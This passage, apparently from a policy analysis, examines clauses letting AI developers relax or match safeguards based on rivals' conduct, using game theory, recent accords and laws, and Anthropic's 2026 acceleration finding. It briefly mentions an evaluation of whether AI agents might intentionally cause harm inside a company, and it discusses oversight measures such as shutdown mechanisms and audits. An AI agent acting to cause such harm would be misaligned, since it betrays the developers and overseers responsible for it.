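If A and B both have a clause like OpenAI's, C's carelessness triggers both. Each may then relax its protections as long as they stay stronger than C's, so both may fall to just above C's level of 3. The weakest developer past the threshold therefore determines how far the others may fall. If C improved to 6, A and B would presumably have to rise above 6, but the clause would not require A to return to 9.

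Suppose these safeguards leave A with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, B with 3% and C with 7%, and the three fail independently. The total risk is then 10.7%. If A and B weaken their safeguards almost to C's level, the total approaches 19.6%. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should prevent this, but the requirement to keep safeguards stronger than C's would not.

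Suppose A and B instead have a duty like Anthropic's, to match their competitors when all those near the threshold can make a strong argument for safety. Assume that a strong argument requires a score of at least 6. Before C gets near the threshold, B has to improve from 7 to 9. Once C gets there with a score of 3, the duty no longer applies and B can stay at 7. The duty also sets no minimum score, so A and B could fall below 3 without breaching it, although other parts of their frameworks might stop them.

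The two kinds of clause can also interact so that a careless developer still affects the others after it has gone. Suppose A has the permission to relax and B has the duty to match. C, the careless developer, reaches the threshold, A drops to just above 3, and then C goes out of business. B's only remaining competitor is A, which can no longer make a strong argument for safety, so B still has no duty to match anyone.

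### Two games

Whether such clauses help depends partly on what each developer would do if it could trust the others. Game theory has two standard models of this. Each cell in the tables below gives developer A's payoff, then developer B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

In the prisoner's dilemma, going ahead pays whatever the other company does:

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
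|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes ahead | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets 1 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. B is in the same position, so both go ahead and get 1, although both would get 3 if they both held back.

The assurance game swaps the two highest payoffs, so restraint pays if the other company is restrained too:

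| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A goes ahead | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the outcome is stable if both companies hold back or if both go ahead. With these payoffs, A does better by holding back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. With more developers, it is harder to trust that all the others will hold back. If one company going ahead is enough to spoil the benefit, and each rival independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that they all do is 64% with two rivals but 41% with four.

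Suppose two companies face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both wait and 1 if both go ahead. If only one goes ahead, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards if the other goes ahead protects it from getting 0. If both companies had such clauses and couldn't break them, neither could go ahead alone, so they would be choosing between 3 each and 1 each. But companies can rewrite their safety frameworks, and each would still gain by going ahead while the other waited. A duty to match has the same weakness, and each company would also benefit from finding a careless rival whose conduct released it from the duty.

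In an assurance game, neither company wants to break its promise as long as it trusts the other, so the outcome depends on what each does when it isn't sure. Two companies with clauses like OpenAI's would hold back until they had confirmed that a rival was careless, so both could end up holding back while knowing little about each other. With promises like Anthropic's, they would have to delay only if they had good evidence that the other was being careful. If other developers imitated Anthropic, as Williams and Freund feared, they might all go ahead even though they would all have preferred to wait.

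Developers' beliefs about which game they are in therefore matter. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs, for example by penalizing companies that go ahead, because better information about rivals isn't enough to make companies hold back. In an assurance game, a reliable way of checking on each other might be enough. A mistaken belief can also be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects its rivals to go ahead regardless will go ahead too.

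Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which everyone may be safer slowing down together, but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables, as does a company's support for a binding joint rule, because joint restraint has a better outcome than a race in both games. The two games differ in what a company would do if it knew that its rivals had already stopped.

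OpenAI's training pause in August and Anthropic's delays in November are somewhat better evidence, because neither company waited for its rivals. They suggest that holding back is sometimes worthwhile even for a company that does it alone, a possibility neither table includes. But the delays lasted weeks, and it's hard to infer from them what either company would do if a decisive lead were within reach.

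### Racing to the precipice

Both tables treat restraint as all or nothing. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race in which each team chooses how careful to be. They make these assumptions:

- Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI would be safe.
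- Safety slows a team down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and only the winner's AI matters.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a catastrophe, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e, between 0 and 1, is the "enmity" between teams, or how much each minds losing.

If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, all *n* teams settle on the same level:

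safety = μ ÷ (*n* × e), up to a maximum of 1

With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, two teams would take full precautions, but four would choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of catastrophe.

If everyone's capability is public, the result depends on how far the leading team is ahead of the second:

safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With enmity at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.4, for a 60% chance of catastrophe. If it were more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With the same enmity and a lead of 0.5, the leading team would take full precautions. This gives some support to a duty to delay while ahead, since a lead lets a team be careful.

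More teams increase the danger in both cases. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams increases the danger when capability matters little but can reduce it when capability matters a lot.

The model's most surprising result is that teams are safest when capabilities are unknown. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the formulas imply no risk in that case but an average risk of about 42% if capabilities are public. This counts against clauses that require companies to find out how close their rivals are. However, the teams in the model can't observe and respond to one another's safeguards, as competitor-conduct clauses are meant to let companies do, so the result doesn't show that openness about safeguards would be harmful. The model also leaves out any danger from the losing teams, although an automated research program could cause a catastrophe without winning the race.

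### Can conditional promises sustain cooperation?

The best argument for conditional promises comes from repeated games. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, describes computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that were won by "tit for tat", a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It works because a player who exploits the other loses the other's cooperation in later rounds.

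Suppose two companies play the prisoner's dilemma above repeatedly, and each holds back until the other goes ahead, then never holds back again. While both hold back, each gets 3 per round. A company that goes ahead first gets 4 in that round and 1 in every later round. Holding back is worthwhile if, after each round, the chance of another is at least one third.

That assumes each company immediately sees what the other has done. If a company could go ahead in secret for six rounds, the chance of another round would have to be at least 83%. If each generation took four weeks, six could pass between two of Anthropic's risk reports. A company that expects the next generation to decide the race also has little reason to worry about retaliation afterward.

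Conditional promises are also more credible than unconditional ones. If a company promised to stop for as long as necessary, whatever its rivals did, keeping that promise might ruin the company, so rivals and governments would have good reason to doubt it. Keeping a promise to stop if the others stop would put the company at much less risk.

This defense works better for a duty to match than for a permission to relax. With a duty to match, careful rivals can get a company to be more careful. A company that uses a permission to relax instead responds to a rival's carelessness by becoming careless too. That may reduce the rival's lead, but it also endangers everyone else, including developers that have done nothing wrong.

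A serious objection to both kinds of clause is that each developer judges its rivals in its own favor. It knows about its own unpublished safeguards but sees only what its rivals disclose, and it may gain commercially from judging them harshly. Suppose two developers both have safeguards that score 7, and each underestimates the other by 2 points. Each thinks the other is at 5 and relaxes to just above that. Each then judges the other to be at about 3 and relaxes again, and after another round both are near 1. Neither was careless at first, and each thought throughout that it was the safer of the two. OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" a rival's conduct is meant to prevent such mistakes, but OpenAI itself does the confirming. The same bias would keep a duty to match a rival's safeguards from applying from the start, because each developer would think the other's safeguards were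 weaker than its own.

### Attempts at joint rules

A joint rule could avoid these problems by applying to every developer at once. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that frontier developers all pause when tests reveal sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A rival's dangerous model would then give every developer a reason to pause, whereas OpenAI's clause can allow it to relax its own safety requirements in response.

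The proposal cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought labs should pause development if they found such capabilities. Developers made or received several proposals for joint action in 2026, but none had yet led to a binding limit on automated research.

On July 28, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatories, including Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki, and noted that both companies had endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure is also the main reason for having a clause on competitors' conduct.

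The letter didn't remove that reason, because it asked for preparations, not a slowdown. The tools might remove it if they worked. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. That would help in both games, since verification builds trust and enforcement changes the payoffs. Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, warned that coordination would raise antitrust issues.

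On September 29, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord calls for four layers of protection at each company: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

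The accord has a useful range of signatories, but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Two companies could both have all four layers and still disagree about how much protection an automated research program needs, or whether to wait for that protection, so the reason for a clause remains. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

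In the Paris Call of November 9, governments and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft agreed to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also commits developers to mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use, which would cover automated research.

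Common evaluations could make it easier to agree which developers had crossed the threshold. But the signatories set no shared risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. A signatory could still face a careless rival that had promised nothing, so the Call doesn't remove the reason for a clause either.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made coordination difficult. In November, Amodei outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier.

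The last two bear most directly on this threshold. The speed limit would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). According to Parekh's summary in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), the pacing rule would bar companies past certain capability thresholds from training or deploying models without matching gains in safety and security.

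Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. If each generation takes four weeks of work with the previous model, a 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to six weeks and cut the number of generations in a year from 13 to about nine. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about 17 weeks, leaving about three generations a year. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. The gap between 14 days and 90 roughly indicates how much more restraint Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to accept it too.

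Among American developers, such a law would remove most of the reason for a clause at this threshold, if regulators could enforce it. A company that waited wouldn't fall behind domestic rivals, because they would have to wait too, and the pacing rule would stop the least careful developer from setting the standard for the others. The speed limit alone would be less effective, since a company could wait 90 days and then proceed with poor safeguards. Much also depends on how pacing would work, and Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argued that no one yet knew what it would mean or how to implement it.

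The law would not cover foreign developers. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so several 90-day waits could use up much of that lead if Chinese developers observed none. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that domestic limits would slow China as well, because its companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If they are right, the lead would shrink by less than the total length of the waits, but an American company could still want a clause that covered foreign rivals.

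## Who can check that the conditions are met

Until developers have a joint rule, each has to judge its rivals for itself. The main provisions require different kinds of knowledge:

| Provision | What the company must establish | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's permission to relax | At least one other developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | "Rigorously confirm" |
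| Anthropic's duty to delay while ahead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | "Clear evidence" |
| Anthropic's duty to match | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument for safety | "Strong evidence" |

OpenAI needs to find only one careless developer, so a single reliable admission could be enough. Anthropic's duty to delay depends on a negative claim about every competitor, including what each will do soon. Good evidence about five companies wouldn't establish that claim, because a sixth could have a secret project.

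Applying OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's duty to match also requires knowledge of rivals' safeguards, which are usually harder to observe than capabilities. A capable model tends to appear in a company's products eventually, but outsiders may never see the monitoring and access controls around a research system.

### Evidence about models that stay inside a company

Anyone can test a released model, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. Outsiders may not even know that an internal model exists. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos,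 but the unreleased models rule that out.

Companies publish system cards with new models, but these give only the developer's own verdict, such as a rating of High for GPT-6.2 Astra or a finding that Gemini 4 Argon reached neither level. A rival wouldn't learn from them about a stronger model that the company hadn't released.

Companies sometimes announce more than that. OpenAI published its August warning about Astra's hacking ability the day after reaching that conclusion, but it did so voluntarily. Announcements can also be hard to interpret. On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of developing an "automated research intern". FutureSearch estimated a 43% chance that this would count as reaching a milestone that required an "autonomous" system, largely because it was unclear whether the announcement fit the definition.

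Anthropic's risk reports contain much more detail about automated research, and must cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But an expert can't always rely on them alone. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report's evidence.

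METR agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. Both reasons depended on the model being public, so a rival could not use either to assess a secret model.

The public version of a report can also give a different impression from the private one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that the pace might plausibly have more than doubled.

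### Outside evaluators and government testers

Outside evaluators can see more than rivals can, but the developer sets the terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed another part of the August report and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither.

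METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. It found that progress had roughly doubled, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers accelerate. This makes it hard for a rival to confirm such a finding, because the evidence that would convince the rival might also show it how to speed up its own research.

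An intermediary could partly solve this problem. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and gave each company a private report. METR then needed the companies' approval to publish non-public evidence. The project examined whether AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside a company, not how much they sped up research. But an evaluator with similar access could tell OpenAI whether a rival had crossed a threshold and had comparable safeguards, without revealing the rival's methods.

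OpenAI would then have to decide whether a verdict without the underlying evidence counts as rigorous confirmation. Voluntary participation is a larger problem, because a careless company has the most reason to refuse. A refusal wouldn't prove that a company is careless, since a careful one might also refuse in order to protect its secrets.

Government testers have shown less about automated research. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation generally test models with the companies' agreement, and much of their published work concerns hacking, biology and ways to get around safeguards. Testing a model can measure how well it performs research tasks, but not how much it speeds up a company's progress. No government body appears to have done a study like METR's of Anthropic.

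Legislators could demand the evidence. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators see the unredacted assessment. Seeing it would help Congress decide whether to regulate, but would help OpenAI apply its clause only if Congress published what it learned.

### Whose threshold counts

OpenAI's clause applies to systems that are High or Critical under OpenAI's framework, and Anthropic's promises to delay apply to models that meet Anthropic's definition. Each company therefore has to interpret a rival's results using its own definitions.

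Suppose a rival used to take 20 weeks to produce a new generation of models, and automation has cut that to 10. Its rate of progress has doubled and seems likely to increase further, so it has passed Anthropic's threshold, but it is well short of the fivefold increase in OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic and OpenAI would disagree about whether the rival had crossed the threshold, even with the same facts.

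The disagreement would affect what each company could do. Anthropic would no longer have a duty to delay if the rival's safeguards were poor, because the rival would have reached Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI could treat the rival as High at most. It might then relax the security controls it requires for self-improvement at that level, but it couldn't use this rival to justify weaker safeguards for a Critical system of its own.

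The rival's own framework might not show whether the conditions are met. Google DeepMind's acceleration level is not defined by a figure, so reaching it could mean that the company's pace had risen by half, doubled or increased fivefold.

Because both numerical thresholds are ratios, a company also needs to know how fast its rival was progressing earlier. Suppose two rivals each now produce a generation every 10 weeks, but one previously took 20 weeks and the other 15. Only the first has doubled its pace, although both may now be equally dangerous. Brinsa notes a similar complication at Anthropic, where a relatively slow period before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is.

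A common test would avoid some of these problems. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a halt when a model's "time horizon" passes two months, as assessed by an independent body. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. Evaluators wouldn't need any information about a company's past progress, but they would still need access to the internal model, as well as enough tasks that take people months. The test would also measure what a model can do, not how much it speeds up research.

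### Confirmation takes months

METR's work at Anthropic shows how long an investigation can take even when a company cooperates. According to Brinsa, METR had access from August 12 to October 29. It published its assessment on November 5, about 12 weeks after it began. That day, METR concluded that the models Anthropic had 16 weeks earlier, on July 15, might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rival producing a new generation every four weeks would complete three generations in 12 weeks and four in 16.

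An investigation could add to the months OpenAI would need to see whether a rival's fivefold pace lasted. If OpenAI waited three months and then investigated for 12 weeks, the rival would have built about six new generations of models by the end, or more than two years of progress at the 2024 pace. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the threshold was met.

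The evidence can also go out of date. Anthropic may publish risk reports six months apart, and each may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. A rival could therefore be relying on a seven-month-old description just before a new report appears, unless Anthropic has published a separate update. A company that looked careless in that description might have improved its safeguards since.

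Because of these delays, OpenAI might get its permission too late to be of much use, which would tempt it to accept weaker proof. Anthropic might instead lose a real lead before it had clear evidence of it, so its duty to delay would never take effect.

### Whether California law would enforce a clause

The companies' frameworks are voluntary, but some laws now require developers to keep certain published promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law largely lets each company decide how much protection its framework provides.

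If a company included a competitor-conduct clause in that legally required framework, it could therefore relax its safeguards without violating the framework, as long as it met the clause's conditions. But the state could enforce those conditions. For example, the attorney general could argue in court that OpenAI hadn't rigorously confirmed a rival's conduct. Currently, only OpenAI decides whether it has done so.

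The document that OpenAI designates for California, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, has no clause about competitors' conduct. Ignoring the conditions in section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework therefore wouldn't necessarily violate California's duty to comply with the designated framework. This is open to dispute, because OpenAI also writes that the two frameworks together describe its practices. Anthropic also addresses California's requirements in separate documents, so its promises about competitors don't become legally binding just because they appear in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

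A company that materially changes its legal framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Using an existing clause doesn't change the framework, so it wouldn't trigger this requirement. Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state's public records law exempts these summaries, so state officials could learn about a risky internal model while competitors remained unaware of it.

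SB 53 doesn't forbid a company from considering its rivals when deciding how much risk to accept, but it limits one version of the marginal-risk argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangers from information that people can already get from sources other than foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). If the only other source is a rival's unfiltered chatbot, the law still covers the danger.

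### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Like California's law, both rely on frameworks that companies write for themselves, so a clause would probably have much the same standing. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. If a company's legal framework included a clause on competitors' conduct, an auditor might be able to check whether the company had met the clause's conditions. The auditor could examine the company's evidence about a rival but would have no right to inspect the rival.

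The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves less room for a clause. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to implementing their frameworks, recording how and why they change them, and giving the EU's AI Office each update within five business days.

They also commit to going ahead only if the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. This tests absolute risk, so a company would struggle to argue that a rival's carelessness made its own model acceptable. Adding a clause on competitors' conduct to its framework probably wouldn't help, because the commitment comes from the Code. The Code lets a company compare a new model with an existing one to show that it is "similarly safe or safer", but the existing model must itself pose acceptable risks, so a careless rival's model would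 be unlikely to qualify.

OpenAI's legal framework is broadly consistent with this. It lists market analyses and lessons from other deployed models among the sources for assessing risk. But for decisions about whether to accept the remaining risk, it lists the scale and probability of harm and whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, and doesn't list competitors' conduct as a factor.

These rules might still not cover automated research. The AI Act mainly concerns models that companies place on the EU market, so a company that used a powerful model only for its own research might not have to pass the EU test until it released that model or a successor.

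### Deceptive statements to consumers and investors

US rules on deception limit what a company can claim, but they don't help it find out about its rivals. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with the framework the law requires, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The prohibition on statements about catastrophic risk could also apply to false statements about the safeguards in a voluntary framework.

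Federal law bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company that advertised strong safeguards and quietly dropped them could break this rule even if the safeguards were voluntary. A published clause would give the company a partial defense, because it had warned people that the safeguards might change. That defense would be weaker if the company's advertising promised the safeguards without qualification and only its framework mentioned the exception. OpenAI's defense would also be weaker if it relaxed its safeguards without the public acknowledgement that its clause requires.

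Securities law prohibits misleading statements to investors, including half-truths. But the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone doesn't violate the main rule against misleading statements. A company that had told investors nothing about its safeguards might therefore have no duty under that rule to announce that it had weakened them. Silence would be riskier for a company that had told investors it followed its framework.

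It can also matter when a company recognizes that it has crossed a threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had apparently already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

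In cases involving Alphabet and Facebook, a federal appeals court held that companies can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already occurred. Anthropic could reply that "imminently" was a clear warning, and that under its policy a model crosses the threshold only when the company concludes that the model has crossed it.

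## Anthropic's November 2026 finding that it met the threshold

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, eight days after telling them that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The announcement was in the second amendment to its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. As Zinner quotes the passage, Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models.

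### The August estimate and METR's review

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic had said publicly that it was still below the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products and systems. AI was significantly speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that other factors had caused the speedup in 2025, though it thought AI was a key reason the faster pace had continued.

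Anthropic based the August estimate on leading indicators, which are early signs of faster progress. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) had recommended using more of these indicators. The report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. In its review of November 5, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR thought the models of July 15 might plausibly have crossed the threshold already,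 although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's pace in October found that scores on a general index of capabilities were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. The confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team concluded that progress had roughly doubled, but a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

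That conclusion also covered only well-specified tasks, but Anthropic defines its threshold by overall capabilities. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The threshold uses two baselines, Anthropic's fastest earlier pace and the pace it would now expect without AI's help. METR's figures fit the first better than the second. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace by October. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, the pace without AI would be about 1.2, and the new pace is only about 1.7 times that. On this rough arithmetic, Anthropic would have to reach about 2.4 times its old pace to double both baselines.

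This may explain part of the disagreement about whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who thought it had, compared the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. It may also explain why Anthropic relied on its expectations, though the company hasn't published its calculation.

Estimates of individual productivity were much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the threshold isn't based on productivity.

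### Three versions of one paragraph

In the original prospectus, filed on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had happened before. It also wrote that it might soon meet the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it. In the November 10 version, it replaced the warning about the threshold with its determination that it had met it, and dropped the sentence about current models.

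Anthropic did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, although that deletion could suggest that a current model had. In the model's system card, dated November 9, Anthropic called this assessment "uncertain" but wrote that the model did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research staff.

Both statements can be true because the threshold is met if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. Suppose progress with current models is 1.8 times the relevant baseline, and Anthropic forecasts that the next models will raise it to 2.2. The company then meets the threshold today, although the system card for its current model can correctly report that the model does not meet it.

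A good reason to count forecasts is that benchmark results reflect research that people and models have already done, so a company that waits for them may act too late. Anthropic's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration strengthens the case for acting on a forecast.

However, outsiders can't check the forecast. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't describe because of Anthropic's redactions. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis matters because the threshold also requires that even greater acceleration seem likely, and a shortage of chips or a long wait for experiments could prevent that acceleration. Readers don't know which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

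METR did not endorse or reject the November 10 determination in its assessment, which it had published five days earlier. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, had said in response to the assessment that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details.

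The timing has also led to suspicion. *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了* (梁, 2026), a Chinese comparison of the two amendments, reported that Anthropic and its existing shareholders planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. At the midpoint, the shares would be worth about $61 billion. IT之家's *Anthropic警示* (2026), a Chinese report on the November 2 amendment, noted that skeptics might see talk of self-improving AI as a sales pitch.

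The way Anthropic disclosed the finding doesn't fit that explanation very well. It listed the finding among the risks that investors should consider, and two days later Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. A better explanation may be that Anthropic wanted to avoid the legal danger of presenting a risk to investors as hypothetical for too long.

### Which promises to delay apply

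Anthropic's two promises to delay depend on whether it has a highly capable model or "will imminently develop" one. The finding doesn't establish either, because Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting a doubling, and its policy doesn't limit how far ahead it may look. In principle, it could meet the threshold because of a model it expects to build in two years, which would hardly be imminent.

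The threshold is a doubling of Anthropic's rate of progress, but the company calls a model "highly capable" only when it concludes that the particular model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic could therefore argue that it has no highly capable model and has not committed to a date for one.

The finding probably means that a highly capable model is imminent. Anthropic writes that it intends the threshold to reflect its definition of highly capable models, so the future models on which the finding is based should qualify when they arrive. METR's estimate of the pace in October was already close to a doubling, so a distant date is unlikely. But the public evidence doesn't prove this, and Anthropic makes the decision.

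If a highly capable model is imminent, the next question is whether Anthropic has clear evidence of a lead. Google's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which found no significant end-to-end acceleration, is some evidence that Google was behind. It is harder to conclude that OpenAI was behind, since it announced an automated research intern in September and rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement in November. Neither fact shows that OpenAI has doubled its pace, but they make it hard to be confident that it won't soon.

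Anthropic said it redacted material that could help other developers accelerate, which implies that it knows something useful that its rivals don't. That would be consistent with a lead but doesn't establish one, because a rival might be just as fast with different methods.

The second promise to delay depends on strong evidence that every competitor near the threshold is careful. If OpenAI or xAI is near the threshold, Anthropic would struggle to find that evidence, because neither company's framework specifies adequate safeguards for fully automated research.

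| Is a highly capable model imminent? | What does Anthropic know about its competitors? | What must Anthropic do? |
|---|---|---|
| No | Anything | Neither promise to delay applies yet |
| Yes | Clear evidence that it leads them | Use the lead to work on safety, delaying as needed |
| Yes | Strong evidence that all those near the threshold are careful | Match them, delaying as needed |
| Yes | Neither of these | Neither promise to delay applies, but Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

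The last row probably describes Anthropic's position in November. If so, the finding that it had met its threshold did not oblige it to delay anything. Anthropic hasn't published its answers to these questions, so it may have reached a different conclusion.

The promise to make a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better and affordable safety measures applies in every row.

### What the finding does require

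Anthropic's own plans for this threshold apply regardless of what its competitors do. One plan is to outdo its bug bounty participants at finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic has finished a version of this, but the comparison it reported in October covered only its biological weapons classifiers, whereas the plan covers its deployment safeguards more generally.

Anthropic must publish the status of these plans in its risk reports. It published the last report by mid-August and allows at most six months between reports, so the next is due by about mid-February 2027. The finding doesn't necessarily bring that date forward. A forecast about future models also doesn't trigger the 30-day deadline for a separate analysis, because that deadline applies only to models already in internal use.

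The requirement for a full outside review might not apply to the next report either, if Anthropic still had no model it labeled highly capable. However, the plans for the threshold include some outside review, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request more. Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested a review of the August report and thought it should at least do so next time.

### Has Anthropic invoked a clause?

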